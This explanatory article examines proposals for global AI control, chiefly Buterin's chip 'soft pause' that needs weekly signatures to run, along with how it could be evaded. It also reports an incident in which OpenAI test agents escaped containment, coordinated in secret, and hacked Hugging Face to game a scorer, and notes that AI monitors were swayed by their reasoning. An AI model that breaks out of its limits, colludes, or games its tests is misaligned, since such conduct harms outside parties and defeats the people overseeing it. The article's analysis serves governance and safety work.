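# Could a global control system for AI be achieved? The debate among AI developers, governments and the crypto sector

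## What a global control system would be and who would have to cooperate

A global control system for AI is any combination of rules, checks and technical means that could limit advanced AI development in every country important to that work. None exists today. Frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models), governments, researchers and the crypto sector (the companies, developers and investors in cryptocurrencies and blockchains) disagree about whether one is possible. Some want a way to slow or stop the most advanced work everywhere at once. Others think such a system can't or shouldn't be built.

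The question became urgent in 2026 because AI systems were doing more of the work of building better AI systems, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, dates the change to roughly that summer. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the world has no tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development as a whole, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop some. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped their test environment and hacked another company, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

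As early as March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Amodei thinks that call made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them, but that the extra time would be worth having now. The governments of the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, according to the science magazine Nautilus.

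### Four strengths of control

People who call for control over AI can mean anything from a common testing procedure to a worldwide stop. Four levels of control are worth separating, because a person can favour one and reject the next.

Shared standards are the weakest form of control. Developers or governments agree on how to test a model and what to report, and each carries out the agreement itself. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is national, but an international one could take the same form.

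One form of control is inspection by outsiders. Amodei proposes that every frontier developer give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and can report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has committed to this and has begun working with such evaluators. Inspection doesn't slow development by itself, but the stronger forms of control depend on it, because competitors have little reason to rely on a promise to slow down if they can't check whether it is being kept.

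A speed limit restricts how fast AI capabilities improve without stopping development. Its supporters call this pacing. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) included speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement among five principles for legislation. Anyone who writes such a limit has to choose what to measure, such as computing power, time between models or test scores, and a company could improve quickly on one measure while standing still on another.

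In its strongest form, a global control system would let one authority, or several acting together, stop the training of new frontier models and keep it stopped. In October more than two dozen researchers proposed a stop of about ten years, enforced through the design of AI chips. The July signatories asked only for tools that would give society the option to buy time, not for a stop itself. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that developers can build AI safely.

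### Compute, training and inference

Most plans for the stronger forms of control focus on compute, the processing power of AI chips. Chips are easier to count than ideas or software because they are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and power.

Developers use compute for training and inference. Training creates or improves a model, which is a very large collection of numbers. The chips run the model on a batch of examples, work out how each number contributed to the errors, adjust all the numbers slightly, and repeat with the next batch. Inference runs a finished model, with its numbers fixed, to answer a question or carry out a task.

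Large training runs have needed many specialised chips because they involve so many calculations. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley and one of the October authors, told Nautilus that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. A single chip would have needed over 30,000 years. The chips also have to exchange results constantly while they adjust the shared numbers, so developers have packed them close together and joined them with very fast links. This makes the sites hard to hide. Fithian describes the Texas data centre where OpenAI trained the model as larger than Central Park, and he argues that a company could hardly run such a job while pretending to use the chips for something else.

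Inference is easier to spread out than training, since a small group of chips can answer one user without waiting for the rest. But the chips that Nvidia sells for large data centres can do both, so counting chips does not show how their owners use them. The line between training and inference has also blurred, because developers now train models partly on the models' own attempts at tasks, and producing those attempts is inference.

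In principle, a limit on frontier training would leave a good deal of computing unaffected. Much of the world's AI compute is not controlled by the leading developers, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. This also makes the limit harder to enforce, because somebody could gather those other chips for a training run.

### What each group holds

Frontier developers hold the models and the expertise to make new ones, but some own little hardware. Epoch AI found in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. The cloud companies would therefore have to cooperate too. Google would have to cooperate both as a frontier developer and as the owner of roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute.

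Chip companies control the hardware supply, which depends on only a few firms at several points. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and one German company, Zeiss, makes the mirrors inside them. Fithian concludes that a handful of governments could cut off the supply of new chips. That would not affect the chips already in data centres, which a control system would need to register or inspect.

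Governments have law, force and export controls, but how much any one government can use them depends on geography. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) distinguishes the country where a firm has its headquarters from the country where the work takes place. Companies headquartered in Switzerland occupy nine positions in the AI supply chain, while operations in Switzerland account for one. Vietnamese companies occupy one position, while operations in Vietnam account for four. Liu and Turobov argue that neither kind of connection amounts to control. A government may be able to close a factory but have no say over the foreign company that owns it.

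These groups disagree about who should lead. Gordon Goldstein, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* that Washington is years away from consensus and that only the AI companies can contain the risks they create. OpenAI, however, said in a June report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules and that no single lab or company should decide the pace. Anthropic said, in a passage cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to agree.

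All these positions face the same difficulty, which Axios compared to a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Here defecting means racing ahead, which wins the lead if a rival slows down and avoids losing it if the rival races too. An agreement can change those incentives only if each party can see what the others do and penalize cheating.

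The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not believe Anthropic's June proposal for a global slowdown mechanism was a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

### Where the compute is

A common estimate, cited for example in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, is that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The US and Chinese numbers match Epoch AI's count of clusters of GPUs, the most common type of AI chip, but that count is from May 2025, a year and a half ago. The EU number has weaker support. *The AI Weekly* (2026), published by the bank MUFG, puts the EU below 5% and credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve.

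Epoch AI has since published two other measures. One, in *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records and domestic production to estimate where chips ended up. The other is based on who owns the chips.

| What Epoch AI measured | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of GPU clusters, by location, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| AI compute since 2022, by country where it ended up, published October 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
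| AI compute, by owner, end of 2025 | over 70% (five largest companies alone) | just over 5% |

The Chinese figures are the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the cluster data for China as a lower bound because coverage is limited and the country discloses little. The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of compute) into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Epoch AI also notes that Chinese companies can rent chips located abroad, which US export rules generally permit. A chip's location, owner and user may therefore fall under three different governments.

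Coverage is the share of the world's relevant compute that a control system reaches. Based on the table, the United States and China, acting together on their own territory, would reach roughly 82 to 90% of it. No other pair of countries comes close, and a system missing even one of them would be badly incomplete.

The remainder is still large in absolute terms. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that pace, a tenth of the stock equals everything the world had about two years before, though gathering so many scattered chips would take a determined organiser. Growth also makes control easier. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity that chip makers sell each quarter doubles every nine months. If that continued, a rule that applied only to new chips would cover about half of all compute within nine months of taking effect.

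The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the American lead fragile because power grids, permits and local opposition slow construction in the United States, while China and the Gulf states try to attract it elsewhere. If that lead shrinks, an agreement that could work with two governments today might need several more by the end of the decade.

### The crypto sector

Cryptography is the mathematics of keeping information secret and proving where it came from. Banks and messaging apps rely on it as much as cryptocurrencies do. The crypto sector uses some cryptographic tools unusually heavily, and several of these recur in proposals for AI control.

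A digital signature is a piece of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with a matching public key. A wallet is the software or device that stores such keys. Any person, company or computer program that has the keys can move the money. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies. Each new block of transactions contains a mathematical fingerprint of the block before it, so a change to an old transaction is immediately visible, and no single operator can rewrite the record.

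A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A person could use one to prove that she is over 18 without giving her date of birth. A stablecoin is a crypto token meant to hold the same value as a currency such as the dollar. A company usually issues it and holds reserves to back it, so authorities have somebody to approach, whereas a cryptocurrency such as bitcoin has no issuer.

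The crypto sector has three roles in AI control. The first is to supply verification tools, which let one party check that another is keeping an agreement. For example, a developer might use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its chips stayed within a limit without exposing its model to a competitor. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed a "soft pause" that would temporarily cut the world's available compute by about 90 to 99% and would use such tools.

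The crypto sector also operates networks that let chip owners rent their chips to strangers for tokens, and others that move payments across borders without a bank. Few authorities control either kind, so these networks could provide computing power and money to people a control system had shut out.

Its third role is political. Crypto companies and investors lobby governments and fund election campaigns, and many people joined the sector because they distrust central authorities. Different people fill these roles, often with opposed interests. A cryptographer who designs proofs for inspectors may welcome a treaty under which someone who rents out a warehouse of chips would lose most of his customers.

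### Four questions for every case

Proposals as different as a chip design and a financial standards body are hard to compare unless we ask the same questions about each: what the system controls, who has to cooperate, how anyone checks compliance, and what happens if someone refuses.

The September accord between the White House and the six companies can serve as a test case. It covers the companies' internal controls, audits and board oversight, but not their chips. Only the signatories have to cooperate, and audits check whether they do. The accord is voluntary, so a company that refuses breaks no law. That may be enough for a first step towards shared standards, but the accord could not support a speed limit on AI development, because a rival outside the group could carry on.

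What can be done about a refusal to cooperate depends heavily on who refuses. A government can fine a company on its own territory or cut off its chips. The means against an unwilling superpower are weaker. Fithian thinks other countries could slow its AI industry a good deal by withholding parts of the supply chain, but that imposing a pause on it would be far harder than reaching an agreement. If a computing network has no operator, there may be nobody who could sign an agreement or receive an order to stop.

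## Buterin's proposal for AI chips that need weekly permission to run

Under Vitalik Buterin's soft pause, a data centre's AI chips would stop automatically unless they received new permission every week, so nobody would have to order a shutdown. Buterin (2025) presented the idea in *d/acc* as the more drastic of two ways to slow dangerous AI. The title is his abbreviation for a programme to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, without giving more power to a central authority.

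Buterin added the stop button, an odd feature for such a programme, in response to criticism. In his first essay on d/acc, about a year earlier, he had made only vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Critics from the AI safety community objected that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, which would leave too little time to build the defences. Buterin found this the most compelling argument against his essay, and asked himself which regulations he would support if the risk were high and time were short.

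### Why he ranked it behind liability

Buterin's first choice was liability, which means letting people sue for the damage AI does. He preferred it because he expected more specific rules to become outdated. California's SB-1047 bill, for example, applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train, whereas a court can decide who caused a harm without any such threshold. Buterin had disagreed with critics who called the bill a threat to open-source AI, but in hindsight he thought it was too closely tied to the technology of its day. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had just trained a strong model for about $6 million, and with newer models costs were moving from training to inference.

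Buterin most favored making users liable, because they decide what an AI is used for. Many users couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so he would also consider holding liable the companies that offer AI as a service and those that build the models. He also suggested making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to do catastrophic harm. Every laboratory and cloud company would then have a reason to improve its security.

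Buterin admits that liability doesn't bind militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster. Liability also works by making people fear lawsuits, so it can do little once an AI is out of control.

Buterin would turn to the soft pause only if he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular" than liability. The goal would be to make it possible to cut the world's available compute by about 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of emergency effort could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He chose hardware because AI quality has depended heavily on compute through several generations of the technology, whereas a limit on training costs had begun to look outdated within a year.

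### How the weekly signatures work

Buterin first mentions simpler methods, such as registering chips and verifying their location, and then describes a cryptographic one. Manufacturers would build a trusted component into AI hardware for industrial use, but not into consumer hardware such as laptops. The component would hold the public keys of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Buterin doesn't name the bodies.

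Once a week, each body uses its secret key to sign a short message meaning "AI chips may run this week". Data centres download the three signatures and pass them to their chips. The component in each chip checks them against the public keys. The chip runs for another week if all three are valid and stops if any is missing.

A body can start a pause by not signing. Nobody has to find the chips or send them a command that an operator could block. An operator can't avoid the pause by cutting a data centre off from the internet, because the chips there would then receive no signatures.

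The signed message doesn't identify a chip, owner or country. Any signature that lets one chip run will therefore let all the others run, so the three bodies can't keep one company going while they stop its rival. They could still cheat by giving the week's signatures only to a favoured army. To prevent this, Buterin's design includes an option for the chip to also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, where anyone could copy them. The proofs that blockchains use for such purposes are short, so the chip could check one without storing the blockchain.

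Buterin's sketch leaves some engineering questions open. The component needs a way to track the current week, or an operator could keep reusing old signatures. Engineers usually prevent such replays by having each device send a fresh random number for the other side to sign, but that would make every signature specific to one device. A clock inside the component would work if the owner couldn't reset it. Alternatively, each signature could allow one week of running time, but an operator could then leave some chips idle and save up permissions for the pause.

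Because the design is all-or-nothing, the three bodies also can't choose how much of the world's compute to cut. They can only stop every chip that has the component, while consumer devices, older chips and the chips of countries that stayed out keep running. Buterin accepts this, arguing that aiming for a cut of 90 to 99% avoids kill switches in laptops and harsh measures against small countries. He also expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to consumers.

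Buterin says the button would do developers little harm until somebody used it. Using it would be very expensive because the same industrial chips train new models and run finished ones. A shutdown would stop AI services that businesses depend on along with the training runs, unless factories made separate chips that could run models but not train them.

### How much compute a pause could stop

If countries holding a share *s* of the world's compute stay out of the scheme, a pause can cut global compute by at most 1 − *s*. The Korea Times cites a common estimate that China has about 15%. Without China, a pause could then remove at most 85% of the world's compute, short of Buterin's 90% goal. Epoch AI's newer figures put China's share at about 10%, in which case the scheme could just reach 90% if every chip elsewhere stopped. The 99% goal would fail if non-participating countries held even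 2%.

The rule could reach some chips in China, although the 85% limit counts them all as out of reach. Chips that foreign factories make after the rule takes effect would contain the component, so a smuggled Nvidia processor would still need its weekly signatures. Epoch AI's middle estimate implies that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute. If that proportion held for future chips and their components stayed intact, the share out of reach would fall from 15% to 10%. But a government that had refused to join would have time to remove the components and no inspectors to stop it.

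If China did not join a pause, the shift in the balance of power might matter more than the compute left uncovered. China's share of the large-scale compute still running would rise from 15% to nearly all of it. An American government would be very unlikely to trigger a pause under those conditions, and a Chinese government would be just as reluctant if the positions were reversed. The scheme therefore needs both countries in practice, even if a pause could cut enough compute without one of them.

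The proposal would also take time to work, because data centres are full of chips without the component and Buterin proposes it only for hardware not yet made. If the world's compute grows *k*-fold each year and every new industrial chip carries the component from today, total compute after *t* years is *k*^*t* times what it was at the start. The old chips, still in place, make up 1/*k*^*t* of that total, so the component covers 1 − 1/*k*^*t* of it.

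According to Epoch AI's data, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, which gives *k* = 3. The data also show that the capacity chip makers sell each quarter doubles every nine months. If the stock grows at the same rate, *k* is about 2.5.

| Yearly growth of the world's compute | Time to 50% coverage | Time to 90% | Time to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (growth of the stock in 2025) | 8 months | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
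| 2.5-fold (current growth of chip sales) | 9 months | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 2-fold (slower growth) | 1 year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 1.5-fold (much slower growth) | 1.7 years | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |

If manufacturers had added the component from the day Buterin published his post, it would now cover roughly 83 to 88% of the world's compute. Refusals to add it would lengthen the delay. If 5% of compute stayed outside permanently, coverage after *t* years would be 0.95 × (1 − 1/*k*^*t*), where *k* is the factor by which compute grows each year. At 2.5-fold annual growth, reaching 90% coverage would take about 3.2 years instead of 2.5.

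This model is crude. Data centres retire old chips, which would speed up coverage. Companies that expected the rule would stockpile chips without the component, which would slow it down, and a factory might keep making such chips in secret. The formula also ignores consumer processors, although somebody could link many of them together.

Its largest omission is that it counts only hardware, while better algorithms get more out of the same chips every year. The old chips left running would therefore be able to do more in 2029 than they can today. Buterin calls both liability and the soft pause stopgaps, because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. At current growth rates, the scheme would also need about five years to reach 99% coverage.

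### Enforcement without an army

One reader told Buterin that a cut of this size was naive without military enforcement, and that such enforcement would never happen. According to Coinlive, Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but answered that nearly every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult. He considers his own less difficult than other pauses because the hardware would enforce it. Governments would make the important decisions before the dangerous period began. Anyone who wanted to break the agreement later would have to manufacture new chips, which would take months of preparation. Under an ordinary pause, someone could cheat by secretly flipping a few switches.

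The reply works well for governments that have already joined. In an ordinary pause, each government would have to keep its own companies shut down for a year or two without being sure that the others were doing the same. Under Buterin's scheme, governments face the temptation not to cooperate earlier, when the danger still seems distant and agreeing requires little of them. Few companies can make advanced chips, so a handful of governments could require the component in most of the world's supply through export rules and factory inspections.

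The proposal doesn't address the reader's point about a government that never joins. A country with its own chip factories could keep making processors without the component, and the three signatories couldn't stop those processors from running. Other countries could withhold chipmaking equipment, but that would only slow the country down, and the chips it already had would keep working. Governments would then face the same question about using force as under any other pause.

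Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that the United States should race to a decisive advantage and then essentially force China to accept a limit on its hardware. Buterin rejects this approach because he thinks it could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralised power. He would instead limit everyone equally and do the hard work of getting them to cooperate.

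### One veto and three keys

Because the chips need all three signatures, any one body can stop them. People who fear runaway AI will see this as a strength, since a single alarmed institution could start a pause. But that institution could also shut down much of the world's AI by mistake, under pressure from a government, or as a threat in an unrelated dispute. Buterin doesn't discuss this danger. It is striking that he would give a single body so much power, since he distrusts central authority. As CryptoPotato reported in *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*, he has also distanced himself from the political campaigns of the Future of Life Institute, to which he gave a large donation.

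Simple failures could also add up. If each body had a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing its signature in any given week, because of a power cut, a cyberattack or a strike, the probability of at least one accidental shutdown across the year's 156 signatures would be about 14%. If two signatures out of three were enough, the probability would fall to about 1 in 6,400, but two bodies would have to agree to a pause. Signing several weeks ahead instead would protect against accidents, but a pause would take several weeks to begin.

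A stolen key matters most when only one of the three bodies has stopped signing, because a thief who holds that body's key can supply the missing signature and keep the chips running. The other two could prevent this by stopping as soon as the first one does, since the thief would then need all three keys. If the chips also require proof of publication on a blockchain, the thief would have to publish his forged permission where everybody could see it and use it to keep their own chips running, so he couldn't secretly exempt himself from the pause.

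A lost key could do more damage, because if a body's secret key is destroyed and the matching public key is fixed in the hardware, every covered chip in the world stops permanently. Manufacturers could avoid this by making the public keys replaceable, but whoever has the authority to replace them would have more power than the three bodies. Buterin's sketch doesn't include rules for that authority, which a workable version would need.

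### Tampering and exempt militaries

The owner of a chip has it for years and can take it apart. Buterin's claim that cheating would require new hardware therefore holds only if removing or bypassing the component is harder than making a new chip. That depends on how the manufacturer builds the component, since a separate part on the circuit board would be easier to bypass than circuits inside the processor.

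A frontier training run uses around 100,000 chips, so a laboratory that spent days defeating the component on one chip would gain very little. A software trick that worked on every chip at once would be far more dangerous.

Buterin suggests random inspections to check compliance. An inspector could cut a chip off from the signatures and see whether it stopped. If a fraction *f* of the chips at a site had been altered and inspectors tested *n* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip would be 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If 1% were altered, 300 tests would have about a 95% chance of finding one. If 0.1% were altered, the same chance would require about 3,000 tests, though so few altered chips would also be of little use for training. The method works only at sites inspectors know about and may enter. Hidden sites would have to be found in other ways, such as through factory shipping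 records.

Military sites would be the hardest for inspectors to enter. Buterin assumes that any government passing an AI safety law will by default exempt its own armed forces and the companies that work closely with them. This assumption is a large part of his case for hardware controls. An official can easily exempt an army from a pause that depends on legal orders, but not from one that depends on signatures that work for every chip or for none, because withholding the signatures would stop the army's chips too.

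That holds for chips a military buys on the open market. A government could still order a special batch without the component, and it would have the money, secrecy and legal power to do so. Under Buterin's design, it would have to start the manufacturing months in advance, and engineers and factory managers would know about it. Inspectors would be more likely to notice this than a secret memo granting an exemption, but they would need access to the factories, and Buterin doesn't say who would give it to them.

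Buterin still dislikes exemptions. In October 2026 he supported the Chinese developer Moonshot AI's decision to leave advanced offensive hacking out of a model's training data, according to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*. He wrote that restricting what people can use AI for is much less bad than restricting who can use it, and warned of a society in which access depends on credentials and nationality.

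### What a weakness in the cryptography would do

The scheme assumes that nobody can produce a body's cryptographic signature without its secret key. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, in tests of unreleased models, each had separately discovered that some of the cryptography used on the internet is weaker than people had thought. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they have existed since the algorithms were designed.

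The companies didn't name any algorithms, so the public doesn't know whether they include a signature scheme. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, because those standards rely on different mathematics. But the US National Security Agency spoke of a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

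If such a weakness affected the signatures in Buterin's chips, anyone able to exploit it could forge the weekly permission and keep chips running through a pause. Requiring three signatures would add no protection if all three bodies used the same algorithm, because one discovery would break all of them. A proof of publication might not help either, since blockchains also rely on digital signatures. But a forger could not use the weakness to shut the chips down, because they stop only when a signature is missing and forgery can only add signatures.

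The people a pause is meant to restrain may be the best placed to find such a weakness. In this case, two frontier developers found it using models they had not released. An AI that had escaped human control might make a similar discovery, and Buterin wants the soft pause so that such an AI would have less compute. The scheme therefore has to withstand attacks from systems more capable than any that existed when its designers chose the algorithms.

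Engineers could reduce the risk by having the three bodies use two kinds of signature scheme between them. The NIST standards include schemes based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and schemes based on hash functions, which reduce any data to a short fingerprint. If all three bodies stopped signing during a pause, a forger would then have to break both kinds.

Changing an algorithm later is harder. OpenAI and Anthropic are bringing forward their own systems' move to the post-quantum standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, which they can do because most of the work is in software. If the circuits that check signatures are permanent, a new algorithm requires new chips. Coverage would then restart from zero and, at current growth, take more than two years to get back to 90%. If the component accepts updates, it has to verify them by their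 signature, which needs to be especially strong. A forger who broke it could install his own rules and could then shut the chips down after all.

A component designed today could use post-quantum signatures from the start, but one designed in January 2025 with the most common algorithms of the time might already need replacing. This doesn't rule the scheme out, but it is a reason to choose the algorithms cautiously and plan for their replacement.

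In September, according to iProUP, Buterin said he was betting about 90% of his net worth that AI would not destroy the security of crypto systems, because the tools that automate attacks also help defenders find and fix flaws. The December findings fit that view so far, since the discoverers reported them to the US government and kept their methods secret. Defenders still need time to replace what is broken, and hardware takes much longer to replace.

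The National Security Agency had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies' joint statement cited cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Opponents of an AI pause make a similar argument about AI research in general.

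### When to slow down

Buterin did not say in his post who would decide that the critical moment had come, or on what evidence. He has returned to the question several times since, usually in response to other people's plans.

In December 2025 the US senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to the construction of large AI data centres. He said they were powering an unregulated sprint to develop AI, as Stocktwits reported in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI Data*. Buterin replied that a slowdown had benefits and that people should distinguish very large clusters from consumer hardware. He thought building the ability to pause would be more effective than stopping construction immediately. He had made the same argument in his original post, where he reasoned that a pause button would impose little burden until somebody needed it.

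By July 2026 Buterin had proposed that governments and companies agree in advance on triggers for a temporary slowdown, such as a global pandemic, a sharp rise in unemployment caused by automation, or signs that people were losing control of AI. Development would continue as usual until one of them occurred. Srugim, an Israeli news site, reported that he urged Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg to use X and Meta's networks to promote publicly verifiable international agreements of this kind. He presented the triggers as a compromise between people who want to accelerate AI and people who want to restrain it. People who expect no disaster would give up little by agreeing to a slowdown if one happens.

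Triggers would also make the three signatories more predictable. A body that had promised to withhold its signature under stated conditions would find it harder to withhold it for political reasons, or to keep signing once those conditions were met. But the triggers need much more precise wording than Buterin's examples. Pandemics happen without AI, and a slowdown would help little against a natural one. Unemployment statistics arrive late, and economists would argue about how much of a rise was due to automation.

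Signs of lost control matter most and are the hardest to define. Some people would say the escape of OpenAI's two test models, disclosed that same month, clearly justified a pause, while others would call it a contained incident that taught the company something. An agreement would have to settle such questions in advance or name somebody to settle them.

In November 2026 Buterin went further by supporting an immediate slowdown in the growth of data centres, without waiting for a trigger. On 3 November, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, Frances (2026) reported, and Sanders then called for a national moratorium. Five days later Buterin wrote on X that he disagreed with the strong emotional reaction against the movement against data centres. He argued that better algorithms would let today's data centres do in four years, and probably sooner, what bigger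 ones could do in two. In his view, the world needs that extra time to protect itself against cyberattacks and biological risks, and science would lose little because many things besides AI hold research back. He concluded that a slowdown in the expansion of compute "seems quite net good".

Local limits on construction are much easier to introduce than a worldwide chip scheme, because they need no treaty and nobody can hide a building site of that size. But they are also much weaker, since a company that can't build in one county can build in another, or abroad.

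Slowing the growth of compute would also delay the chip scheme's coverage, which depends on new chips outnumbering old ones. If growth fell from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year, reaching 90% coverage would take almost six years instead of two and a half. Anyone who wants both slower growth and the chip scheme would do best to get the component into production before growth slows.

Buterin's most recent argument is about who should hold the power to stop AI. The blogger Scott Alexander had discussed a "Plan C", under which a supposedly safe company would gain a decisive lead, halt its rivals around the world, make its AI safe behind closed doors and share the benefits afterwards. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin objected that several companies could each believe they were the safe one and treat the others as a threat. He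 suggested a "transparent sandbox" that would split a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, between several jurisdictions so that no single organisation could easily control the whole model. The weekly signatures for chips would also make the use of powerful AI depend on several parties at once.

His alternative to Plan C also includes public access to model weights, alongside cryptographic checks and international oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). He thinks open models reduce the advantage of closed laboratories and give more people the tools to defend themselves. But open models would make a soft pause less effective, because anyone who had downloaded one could keep running it on consumer hardware or older chips, and no international body could withdraw permission for that hardware.

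## The AI companies' plan to slow down together

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and data. The models were working as agents, carrying out long series of actions without a person directing each step. OpenAI had given them hacking exercises and meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The AI industry has since used the attack as its main example in arguing for a slowdown.

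METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best count. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and OpenAI let its researchers study the records. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

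The agents did all this to cheat on a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and some of those were impossible because of mistakes in the test. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would check whether they had reached each answer by the intended method. It didn't, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents noted that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused.

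A team at OpenAI had noticed related behaviour in late May, but the company linked the attack to its agents only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. OpenAI had not run its usual monitoring on these tests, and it later found that this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed its largest training runs and called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

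### What the employees asked for

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed on 28 July. It asks only for government help in developing tools to slow down, and does not say when anyone should use them.

Signatures had risen to 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, as well as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Axios contrasted this with earlier campaigns to slow AI, which had come from sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres.

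Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape the statement's wording. OpenAI also endorsed the statement as a company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI as saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", which a company can agree to without changing its present plans.

The statement may still have been useful. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the smaller developer Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that it helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Common knowledge is something everyone knows and knows that the others know. A company that privately wants to slow down has little reason to raise the subject if it believes its rivals would refuse. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing the tools before the government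 got involved.

### Amodei's first two steps

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. One is recursive self-improvement, which he thinks could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control AI. The other is the Hugging Face attack. It did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He asks every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

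His plan starts with independent evaluators embedded in every company, who would examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Examining training matters because the model behind the July attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a test before release would have missed it.

METR's visit to OpenAI suggests how such inspections might go. Three researchers spent six days there, and OpenAI shared more than a thousand complete records of its agents' actions and reasoning. But OpenAI chose the period they could study and could remove non-public information from the report. The records were so long that the researchers had to use AI models to read much of them. METR's chief scientist called those models "very credulous" and said the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed them, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs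 were kept on a short leash*.

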